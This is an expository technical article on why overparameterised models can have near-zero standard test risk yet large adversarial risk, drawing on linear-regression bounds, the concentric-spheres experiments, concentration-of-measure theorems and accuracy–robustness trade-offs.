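# The gap between standard test risk and adversarial risk in overparameterised models

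## Standard risk, adversarial risk and models that fit their data exactly

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes inputs paired with answers, such as photographs and the names of what they show, and returns a model that predicts the answers for new inputs. The model is usually judged by its standard risk, which is its average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Its adversarial risk is its average error when an adversary can first move each new input a short distance to where the model does worst. A model can have almost no standard risk but a very large adversarial risk. This contrast is most puzzling in overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can therefore fit their training data exactly, including any mistakes in it.

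The subject grew out of two surprising findings. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that deep networks misclassify images after changes too slight for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits made no errors on its training images and 1.64% on test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every training image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. Their logistic regression distinguished threes from sevens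 with 1.6% error, but its error rose to 99% when they shifted each pixel by up to 0.25. The second finding came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, who replaced a share of the labels in a set of small photographs with random ones. Their networks fitted every label at every level of corruption, and test error rose only gradually as the share of wrong labels grew.

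### The two risks in formulas

Take regression first, where the answer is a number. Let $x$ be a fresh input, $f$ the model and $f^{\ast}$ the true function, meaning the average label at each input. With $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation budget, the largest distance the adversary may move an input, the standard risk $R$ and the adversarial risk $R_{\varepsilon}$ are

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^{\ast}(x))^2\big],\qquad R_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-f^{\ast}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

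Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, work with this pair, averaged in addition over the training labels and the true parameters. For classification, where the label $y$ is a category, probabilities of error replace the squared errors:

$$R(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big],\qquad R_{\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{for some}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

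The two risks are equal at $\varepsilon=0$, and adversarial risk never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows. Distance is usually Euclidean, but work on images often uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

Real labels contain noise, so error can be measured against either the noisy label or the true function. For standard risk, the choice is harmless. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) sets out that the squared error against noisy labels equals the squared error against the true function plus the variance of the noise, which is the same for every model. In classification, a model's error rate against noisy labels is at most that of the best possible classifier plus the probability that the two disagree. For adversarial risk, the noise no longer adds the same amount to every model's error. An adversary who knows the noisy label pushes the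 prediction further away from it, so the noise and the shift in the prediction add together before the error is squared. This produces an extra term that depends on how sensitive the model is. Measuring error against the true function removes that term from the comparison.

A definition of adversarial risk must also specify what the prediction at the shifted input should agree with, and this choice causes more trouble. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by this choice.

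- The *corrupted-instance* definition, used in the formulas above, asks for the true label of the original input.
- The *error-region* definition asks for the true label of the shifted input.
- The *prediction-change* definition asks only that the model repeat its own prediction on the original input, whether or not that prediction was right.

These definitions agree when the model is right on the original input and no permitted change can alter the true answer, which is a fair assumption for invisible changes to a photograph. Otherwise they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" exactly when every bit on some list equals 1. Suppose the true list has 4 bits and the model's list has 40. By their theorems, changing the model's prediction on a random input takes about 20 bit flips on average, so the model looks robust by that measure. Yet 5 flips are enough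 to get from any input to one the model gets wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it is difficult to apply in practice because labels for the shifted inputs are not normally available. The corrupted-instance definition avoids this problem by using the original input's label, even when the shift changes the correct answer. As a result, even the true function can have positive adversarial risk.

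One remedy is to allow only label-preserving perturbations, which leave the true label unchanged. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial perturbation, so the true function has none at any input. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) also require the score that determines the label to stay fixed. When the true score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w^{\ast}$, the adversary can use exactly the shifts at right angles to $w^{\ast}$, and they derive exact formulas for the risk in that case. Since the restricted adversary has fewer options, the risk under it never exceeds the risk under an unrestricted one.

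### Why a small standard risk guarantees so little

A classifier's standard risk is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh input. Its adversarial risk, in the error-region version, is the probability that a fresh input is misclassified or lies within $\varepsilon$ of an input that is. Standard risk puts no useful upper limit on adversarial risk, because misclassified inputs can be very rare and still lie within $\varepsilon$ of almost every input.

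For some distributions this is unavoidable. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of $d$ bits and prove that, for any classifier with a 1% error rate on any problem, changing about $1.17\sqrt{d}$ bits per input can raise the error to 50%, and changing about $2.34\sqrt{d}$ can raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can fail on nearly every input when an adversary changes about 2% of the bits. Photographs are not uniformly random strings, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover images or voices.

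A regression model can be easy to attack even when all its errors on ordinary inputs are small. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows how this happens in a linear model. After training, the weight vector contains a residue $v$ that is unrelated to the true function. A random test input is not aligned with $v$, so the contributions of its many coordinates largely cancel. An adversary can shift the input in the direction of $v$, so that every coordinate of the shift contributes with the same sign. In this model, the residue adds $\|v\|^2$ to the standard risk, while a label-preserving shift of length $\varepsilon$ can change the output by $\varepsilon\|v\|$. The paper lets $\varepsilon$ grow like $\sqrt{d}$, which corresponds to a fixed small change per coordinate, so in high dimension the change in output can be large even when the added standard risk is negligible.

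### The linear case

For linear regression the relation between the two risks is simple enough to derive in a few lines. Let the model predict $w\cdot x$ and let the truth be $w^{\ast}\cdot x$. After a shift $\delta$ the prediction misses the target by

$$x\cdot(w-w^{\ast})+\delta\cdot w .$$

The adversary controls only the second term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that term lies between $-\varepsilon\|w\|$ and $+\varepsilon\|w\|$, and it reaches these extremes when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. The adversary picks whichever sign makes the existing error larger. The worst squared error at $x$ is therefore

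$$\big(|x\cdot(w-w^{\ast})|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2=\big(x\cdot(w-w^{\ast})\big)^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|\,|x\cdot(w-w^{\ast})|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2 .$$

The middle term is never negative, and because $2ab\le a^2+b^2$ it is never more than the sum of the other two. Averaging over $x$ gives the bounds that Hao and Zhang use:

$$S\le R_{\varepsilon}(w)\le 2S,\qquad S=R(w)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2 .$$

Up to a factor of two, then, the adversarial risk of a linear model depends on its standard risk and the length of its weight vector, and on nothing else. These two quantities count errors in the weights very differently. If the inputs have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, the standard risk is the sum, over coordinates, of the squared error in each weight times the variance of that coordinate. A wrong weight on a coordinate that hardly varies costs almost nothing. In $\|w\|^2$ the same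 weight counts in full, since the adversary is free to move the input in directions where natural inputs hardly move. (For a max-norm budget the argument is the same, with the sum of the absolute weights in place of $\|w\|$. That sum can grow in proportion to the dimension, which is the core of the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave.)

Suppose the true function is the first coordinate of the input, which has variance 1. The model gives this coordinate the correct weight of 1, but it also has a spurious weight vector of squared norm 25, spread evenly over 100,000 further coordinates of variance 0.0001 each. The standard risk is $25\times 0.0001=0.0025$, so the model is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. Its squared norm is 26, which at $\varepsilon=0.2$ gives $S=0.0025+0.04\times 26=1.0425$. For Gaussian inputs, the exact adversarial risk is about 1.12.

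| Predictor | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 | Label-preserving shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true function | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The model with spurious weights | 0.0025 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under attack, the nearly perfect model does worse than a predictor that ignores its input. The shift is small, at about 6% of the length of a typical input (about 3.3), and it moves each of the 100,000 coordinates by about 6% of its standard deviation. A shift of the same length in a random direction would add only about 0.00001 to the risk. The last column gives the risk when shifts that change the correct answer are forbidden. Those shifts account for all of the true function's adversarial risk of 0.04, but forbidding them barely lowers the model's.

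### Interpolation, double descent and benign overfitting

Fitting noisy labels exactly can produce a vector of 100,000 spurious weights. Exact fitting is called interpolation, and overparameterised models often have enough parameters to do it. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters that can reproduce any labels on $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. One network in their experiments had about 1.6 million parameters for 50,000 training images. Without explicit regularisation (penalties or other devices that discourage complicated fits), it reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and 85.75% accuracy on test images. The same network reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was then no better than guessing.

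*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists. On the classical account, models perform well on test data because they come from a simple class. A simple class could not have fitted random labels, but the networks did, so the simplicity of the class cannot explain why they generalise.

A model's risk depends in large part on which exact fit the training procedure selects. When parameters outnumber training examples, many parameter settings fit the data exactly, and their predictions on other inputs can differ widely. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain a linear combination of those inputs. Only one exact fit is such a combination, and it is the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

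Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed how this preference for small norms affects models as they grow. They fitted models to 10,000 handwritten digits using increasing numbers of random features, which are fixed random functions of the input, and set the features' coefficients by least squares. Test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where an exact fit first became possible and the model had no predictive ability left. With still more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. This second fall is called double descent. The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same point and then shrank. Their proposed explanation is that a larger model contains smoother exact fits for the procedure to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, cautions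 that bigger models do not always predict better.

Benign overfitting is a stronger claim: the model fits all the noise in the labels, and its standard risk still tends to the best achievable value as the data grow. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training point, also fits every label, but its error settles at roughly twice the optimum. Ranade and Sahai cite it as the standard example of "tempered" overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the minimum-norm interpolator overfits benignly. Roughly, the inputs must have many more directions of low variance than there are training examples, so that the fitted noise can spread out among them. The noise stays in the weights, but it hardly affects standard risk because ordinary inputs vary little in those directions. An adversary can move inputs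 along them.

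## Two concentric spheres: rare errors close to almost every input

Label noise can give a model a small standard risk and a large adversarial risk, but this can also happen when every label is correct. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; also cited under its first title, *Adversarial Spheres*) shows this on an artificial problem. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, equally likely to lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred on the origin. The label identifies the sphere. The classes never overlap, and comparing the point's distance from the origin with 1.15 always gives the correct label.

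### Errors that 20 million test points did not reveal

Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, each used once. It made no errors on 10 million fresh test points from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving it step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, rescaling it to its original length after each step. The rescaling keeps the point on its sphere, so its true label doesn't change, and any error the search finds is an input that the test could have contained.

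Starting from the inner sphere, the search reached an error after an average distance of 0.18. Natural inputs are much farther apart. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Errors were harder to find in fewer dimensions. At 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7, and below 100 the search found no errors, though this does not prove that there are none.

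Flat slices through the 500-dimensional space show why random testing missed the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary runs almost midway between the two spheres, but in a slice along two directions that the search found, the network misclassifies the whole outer circle.

### An ellipsoid with hundreds of wrong axes

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose boundary has a simple formula. Their quadratic network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output is the total of these squares, multiplied by one number and shifted by another. After a rotation of the coordinates, the network answers "outer sphere" exactly when

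$$a_1z_1^2+a_2z_2^2+\dots+a_{500}z_{500}^2>1 ,$$

so its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. Consider the points that lie exactly on axis $i$. The one on the inner sphere has $z_i^2=1$, and the network gets it wrong if $a_i>1$. The one on the outer sphere has $z_i^2=1.69$, and the network gets it wrong if $a_i<1/1.69\approx 0.59$. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

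A hidden layer of 500 units can already produce every such ellipsoid, so the other 500 units add parameters without adding new boundaries. The harm comes from the network's freedom to set 500 separate coefficients when the task needs only a single radius. A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the axes, so the network's answer there depends on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small.

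In an extreme case, 250 coefficients equal 0.5 and the other 250 equal 1.1, so all 500 are wrong. Their average is 0.8, well inside the permitted range, and the model misclassifies a random point on either sphere with probability below $10^{-18}$. But an adversary can shift squared length from the first 250 axes to the others, and a point on the inner sphere crosses the boundary once the others hold five-sixths of it. From a typical starting point, that takes a move of only about 0.36.

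Trained networks ended up in a similar state. With unlimited fresh data, the quadratic network learned a perfect ellipsoid. With one million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points per sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. (Elsewhere the paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of $10^{-11}$ for a training set of this size.) Even when the network started as a perfect ellipsoid, the search could find errors after 1,000 steps of further training, because training lowers the average loss, which can fall while individual coefficients leave the permitted range.

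This network has about 500,000 parameters, fewer than its one million training examples, so the gap between the risks does not depend on overparameterisation. A network can have a tiny standard risk even when it is too small to be perfect. With 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions, at least half of the coefficients are zero, so the network must make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rates at $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one.

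### Why the errors cannot be far away

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this task. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a random point of that sphere is in $E$. The argument has three steps.

1. The adversarial risk at budget $\varepsilon$ is the probability of $E_\varepsilon$, the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $E$. The average distance from a random point to $E$ is $\int_0^\infty \big(1-\Pr[E_\varepsilon]\big)\,d\varepsilon$, so it is largest when $E_\varepsilon$ grows as slowly as possible.
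2. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, the slowest-growing set of probability $\mu$ is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes. No set of errors is farther from a random point, on average, than a cap of the same probability. (The same inequality also limits how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy labels.)
3. In high dimension, a single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with variance $1/d$. The cap of points whose first coordinate exceeds $t/\sqrt d$ therefore has probability $\mu$ when $t=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so its distance from the cap is about $t/\sqrt d$.

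Together these steps give

$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The quantile $t$ grows slowly as errors become rarer, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$. The last column below uses 150,000 dimensions, about the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | $t$ | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 150,000 |
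|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 9.3 | 0.41 | 0.024 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, only about doubles the maximum average distance to the nearest error. The first network's average of 0.18 is consistent with this, since an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow an average of at most 0.23.

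Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close real ones come to the limit. They used three architectures and five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and trained each combination four times. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure an error rate during training, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the bound allows. Architecture and amount of data affected this distance almost entirely through the error rate, so on this task a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

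### Other distributions with the same property

The proof relies on concentration of measure, the property of some spaces that every set of substantial probability is close to almost all points. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) used this property to prove a general theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Let $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ be the largest probability that can lie farther than $\varepsilon$ from a set containing at least half of all probability. Suppose a classifier's standard risk $\mu$ is greater than $\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$, and let $S$ be the set of points farther than $\varepsilon_1$ from every error. If $S$ had probability one half or more, the points within $\varepsilon_1$ of $S$ would have probability at least $1-\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$, which is more than $1-\mu$. Those points would then include an error, which contradicts the definition of $S$. So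 $S$ has probability below one half, and perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon_1$ raise the adversarial risk above one half. Allowing a further $\varepsilon_2$ raises it to at least $1-\alpha(\varepsilon_2)$, by the definition of $\alpha$.

For many standard distributions, rescaled so that a typical input has length about 1, $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is at most $k_1e^{-k_2\varepsilon^2d}$ for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. This bound holds for Gaussian distributions and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. It also holds for any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the share of coordinates changed. In all these cases, a budget proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)/d}$ is enough.

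Dohmatob's *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2018) assumes that each class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality. Under this inequality, turning the class distribution $P$ into any other distribution $Q$ requires moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, where KL is the relative entropy and $\sigma$ acts as the natural noise level of the class. If $Q$ is $P$ restricted to the errors, which have probability $\mu$ under $P$, the relative entropy is $\ln(1/\mu)$. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$. The inequality holds for Gaussian distributions whose variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for the uniform distribution on a sphere, and for smooth transformations of either. On the unit sphere $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, which gives the rate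 that Gilmer and colleagues found.

These theorems give no guarantee for a classifier with no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates them from results that apply even to perfect classifiers. Those results replace the set of errors with the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes. If no class takes up more than half of the space, that set covers at least half of it.

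- Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces each image from a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$, a shift of length $2L$ can change any classifier's answer on more than 80% of images. Such a shift is small when the Gaussian vector has many dimensions and the generator is smooth.
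- Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that inputs fill the unit cube and that the density of a class never exceeds $U$. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or within $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, with probability at least $1-Ue^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. If the class fills half of the cube evenly, then $U=2$, and a budget of 1 affects at least 98.6% of its members. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, the cube's diagonal is 55. (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected a misprint in the exponent, and the formula here includes the correction.)

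Both results count shifts that change the true answer, so neither limits robustness to label-preserving perturbations.

### Do photographs concentrate?

The main objection to applying these theorems to photographs is that people can classify photographs and are not fooled by tiny changes. The theorems hold for any classifier, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues therefore accept that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional Gaussian input can describe natural images.

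Handwritten digits behave differently from the sphere. A random point on the sphere varies equally in all directions, whereas about 100 directions account for most of the variation among digit images. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct an artificial set of errors by cutting off the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction of greatest variation. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with a 1.4% error rate. So errors on digits need not be close when the error rate is 1%, and the ordinary network is much more fragile than a network with its error rate has to be. A cut along a direction of little variation contained only 1 digit in 10,000, but the average distance to it was 0.084.

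Dohmatob interpreted the digit data as more favourable to the theory. As the allowed perturbation grew, a network with 98% accuracy on digits lost accuracy slowly at first and then abruptly, as the theorem predicts for concentrated data. But this result covers only one network, so the artificial set of errors is better evidence about which errors are unavoidable for any classifier on these data.

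Researchers have also tried to measure concentration directly in image collections. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, gave an estimate that provably converges to the true value as the sample grows. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) bases its estimate on flat cuts. Such a measurement gives an upper limit on how robust any classifier with a given error rate can be. Fawzi and colleagues obtained limits of this kind from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For any classifier, a change of at most 10% of an image's length must be enough to alter the answer for a quarter of the images. The measured change was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which is still 50 times below the limit. Fawzi and colleagues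 think their limit is too high, but if it is roughly right, concentration explains only a small part of the fragility of these networks.

The number of pixels alone does not determine how robust a classifier can be either. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging digit images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, relative to the length of the image vector. The extra dimensions would make the images easier to attack, but the density limit $U$ rises by exactly enough to cancel the effect. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary networks became more fragile on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. They also found that networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on enlarged digits of nearly equal dimension. Their explanation is that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and less tightly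 clustered, so $U$ is smaller.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) states that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a set of very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for this in photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They enclosed each class in a box and found a volume of about $e^{-\lambda d}$. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With densities this high, the cube theorem is uninformative unless the adversary changes a typical pixel by at least half of the range from black to white. Real attacks needed changes of about 1% of the range or less. The volume estimates are rough because most of the 30,000 or more images per class were altered copies of far fewer originals, but the theorem would remain uninformative even if $\lambda$ were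 far smaller.

Even so, attacks became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, and compared the most robust ones at 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for the generated ones. The cube theorem cannot explain this trend because it gives no information about these images. Small volume also does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. The classes must be well separated too, which is generally impractical to check for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

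One reply to the objection avoids assumptions about natural images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) starts from a single image and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution, so they concentrate however the original images are distributed. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the copies, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 1% error rate, that bound is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 39 in a photograph with 150,000 values. The paper also estimates the distance from the clean image to the nearest error by treating the errors as everything beyond a flat boundary. In two examples the estimates were 0.081 and 0.246, and attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189.

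This makes adversarial examples unsurprising for any network that sometimes fails on noisy images. But the bound uses the error rate under noise, which can be high even when the standard risk is very low, so the result does not restore a link between standard and adversarial risk on photographs.

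## Many weak features: the most accurate classifier is not the most robust

On the two spheres, the perfect classifier is also robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the most accurate classifier fails on almost every attacked input. The failure does not depend on wrong labels, surplus parameters or a shortage of data, so the problem serves as a control for cases where one of these might be the cause.

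### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $q$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is about $3/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 of these weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each is nearly useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

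Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta$, which is 0.06 in this example. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature changes its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, as if the input belonged to the other class. The first feature is safe because a change of 0.06 cannot turn $1$ into $-1$.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 5% | 5% |
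| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Best combination of all features | 0.05% | over 99% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this trade-off. On an ordinary input the weak features favour the true label, and the first feature agrees with them with probability $q$. On an attacked input they favour the wrong label, and the first feature agrees with them with probability $1-q$. Let $A$ be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and $B$ the same probability when the first feature disagrees. Answering against the weak features is an error on ordinary inputs and correct on attacked ones, so

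$$\text{standard risk}\ \mu=qA+(1-q)B,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=(1-q)A+qB .$$

Multiplying $\mu$ by $q/(1-q)$ gives $qB$ plus $q^2A/(1-q)$, and the second term is at least $(1-q)A$ because $q\ge 1/2$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-q}\,\mu .$$

For $q=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with a standard risk of 1% has an accuracy of at most 19% under attack, and one with a standard risk of 4% has at most 76%. At a standard risk of 5% the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature attains. For a standard risk below 5%, a classifier must follow the weak features on some of the inputs where they contradict the first one, and these inputs make up 5% of ordinary inputs but 95% of attacked ones.

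This bound comes from the distribution, so more data cannot remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a support vector machine trained on unlimited data. This is a linear classifier that penalises answers too close to its boundary. When the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and reaches an accuracy of $q$ both with and without an attack.

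*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) finds the trade-off in a broader family of problems. Suppose feature $i$ is independent of the others within each class, with mean $m_iy$ and variance $\lambda_i$. The most accurate classifier gives it a weight of $m_i/\lambda_i$. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk for a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ gives it a weight of $m_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ is zero at $\varepsilon=0$ and grows with $\varepsilon$. The first rule gives large weights to weak features that vary little, and the second reduces those weights. If all variances are equal, the two rules give the same classifier and the trade-off disappears.

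Kumano's simplified transformers learn each new task from examples in their input, and the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy persists even with infinitely many tasks and examples. It also appeared in larger transformers classifying photographs from Caltech-256, where adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

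### Problems whose true answer is robust

Hao and Zhang object that the model of Tsipras and colleagues allows no classifier to be both accurate and robust, so it cannot explain failures on problems where the true labelling is robust. Human vision suggests that classifying photographs is such a problem. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that a model might rely on such features even where a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust exists.

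*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) strengthens the objection by arguing that image classes are well separated. If inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, then assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to shifts shorter than $r$, because a shifted input stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

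However, a finite collection of images cannot establish such separation. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3, or 50 times the budget, in at least one feature. Any sample of realistic size would therefore look well separated, even though no accurate classifier is robust.

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust solution. A learning algorithm can find a perfectly accurate linear classifier for every one of them, yet a robust classifier need not be learnable. (Minimum-norm regression on noisy data is another case of a robust truth and a fragile model.)

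### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a problem in which a shortage of data is the only obstacle to robustness. Inputs of class $y$ are Gaussian with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so in high dimension each coordinate is mostly noise.

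When $\theta$ is known, one can predict $y$ from the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. This inner product has mean $yd$ and a standard deviation of only $c\,d^{3/4}$, and changing every coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ shifts it by at most $\varepsilon d$. In high dimension the classifier is therefore almost perfect, even under attack with $\varepsilon=1/4$.

Suppose the learner sees a single labelled example $(x,y)$ and uses $w=yx$ as its weights. On a fresh example $(x',y')$, the margin $y'\,w\cdot x'$ is about $d$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. If $c$ is small enough, the standard risk is at most 1%.

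As in the linear model of Ranade and Sahai, the noise in the weights hardly matters on a random input, but an adversary can easily exploit it. The adversary lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d$. The reduction exceeds $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1.25/\sigma$, a threshold that shrinks as the dimension grows. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so robustness to a fixed $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

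Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. They draw the entries of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. Given $n$ training examples, the learner's best description of a new input of class $y$ is a Gaussian centred on $yz$, where $z$ is its estimate of $\theta$. The entries of $z$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. If none of them exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the adversary can shift every input by $-yz$, which centres both classes on zero, so the learner can do no better than chance. The largest of the $d$ entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times the typical size, so this attack works until $n$ reaches the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$.

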